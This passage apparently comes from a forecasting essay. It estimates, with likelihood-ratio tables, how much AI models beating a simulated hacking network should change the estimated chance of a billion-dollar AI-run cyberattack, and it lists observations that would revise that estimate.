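There isn't enough evidence to calculate a likelihood ratio, so the figures in the next table are also the author's estimates. They are for a billion-dollar AI-run attack within 18 months. The last column applies each ratio to a 5% chance of an attack, estimated before seeing any test results.

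| Estimate | Crossing if an attack is coming | Crossing if no attack is coming | Likelihood ratio | 5% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | 65% | 1.1 | 5.4% |
| Central | 80% | 40% | 2 | 9.5% |
| High | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 19% |

The first column is fairly high because AI agents that can run a huge attack should usually be able to beat a simulated network. It is below 100% because the spying campaign came before any crossing. The second column is the main reason the central ratio is low. AI companies are improving their models' programming and hacking skills whatever criminals plan to do, so a model could easily have beaten these networks even if no such attack was coming. The range is wide because the second column rests almost entirely on judgement.

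A forecaster starting at 5% would need a likelihood ratio of about 8, well above this range, to reach the claim's 30%. One who already thought an attack more likely would need a lower ratio. On the central figures, a failure to beat the network would have lowered the 5% to 1.7%, a larger proportional change than the rise after a success. The indicator was therefore more useful for lowering concern than for raising it, but it can no longer lower concern because models have now beaten even the hardest network.

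These observations by December 2027 would change the central ratio of 2. The new values are again the author's estimates, each assuming that nothing else on the list happens:

| Observation | New central ratio |
|---|---|
| Investigators find that AI agents did most of the work in several attacks costing over $10 million, all using models that had beaten a network beforehand | 3 |
| Models that beat a network with human defenders also do clearly better against real, monitored systems than models that fail it | 2.5 |
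| AI agents carry out most of an attack costing over $10 million using a model that had failed the named network | 1.5 |
| Anyone can download a model that beats Zero Energy for at least six months, and no AI-run attack costing over $10 million follows | 1.5 |
| A model trained on simulated networks beats Zero Energy but does no better than its predecessor against real systems | 1.3 |

If a year passes without a large AI-run attack while companies keep the strongest models behind effective safeguards, the ratio should barely change, because the access link would not have been tested.
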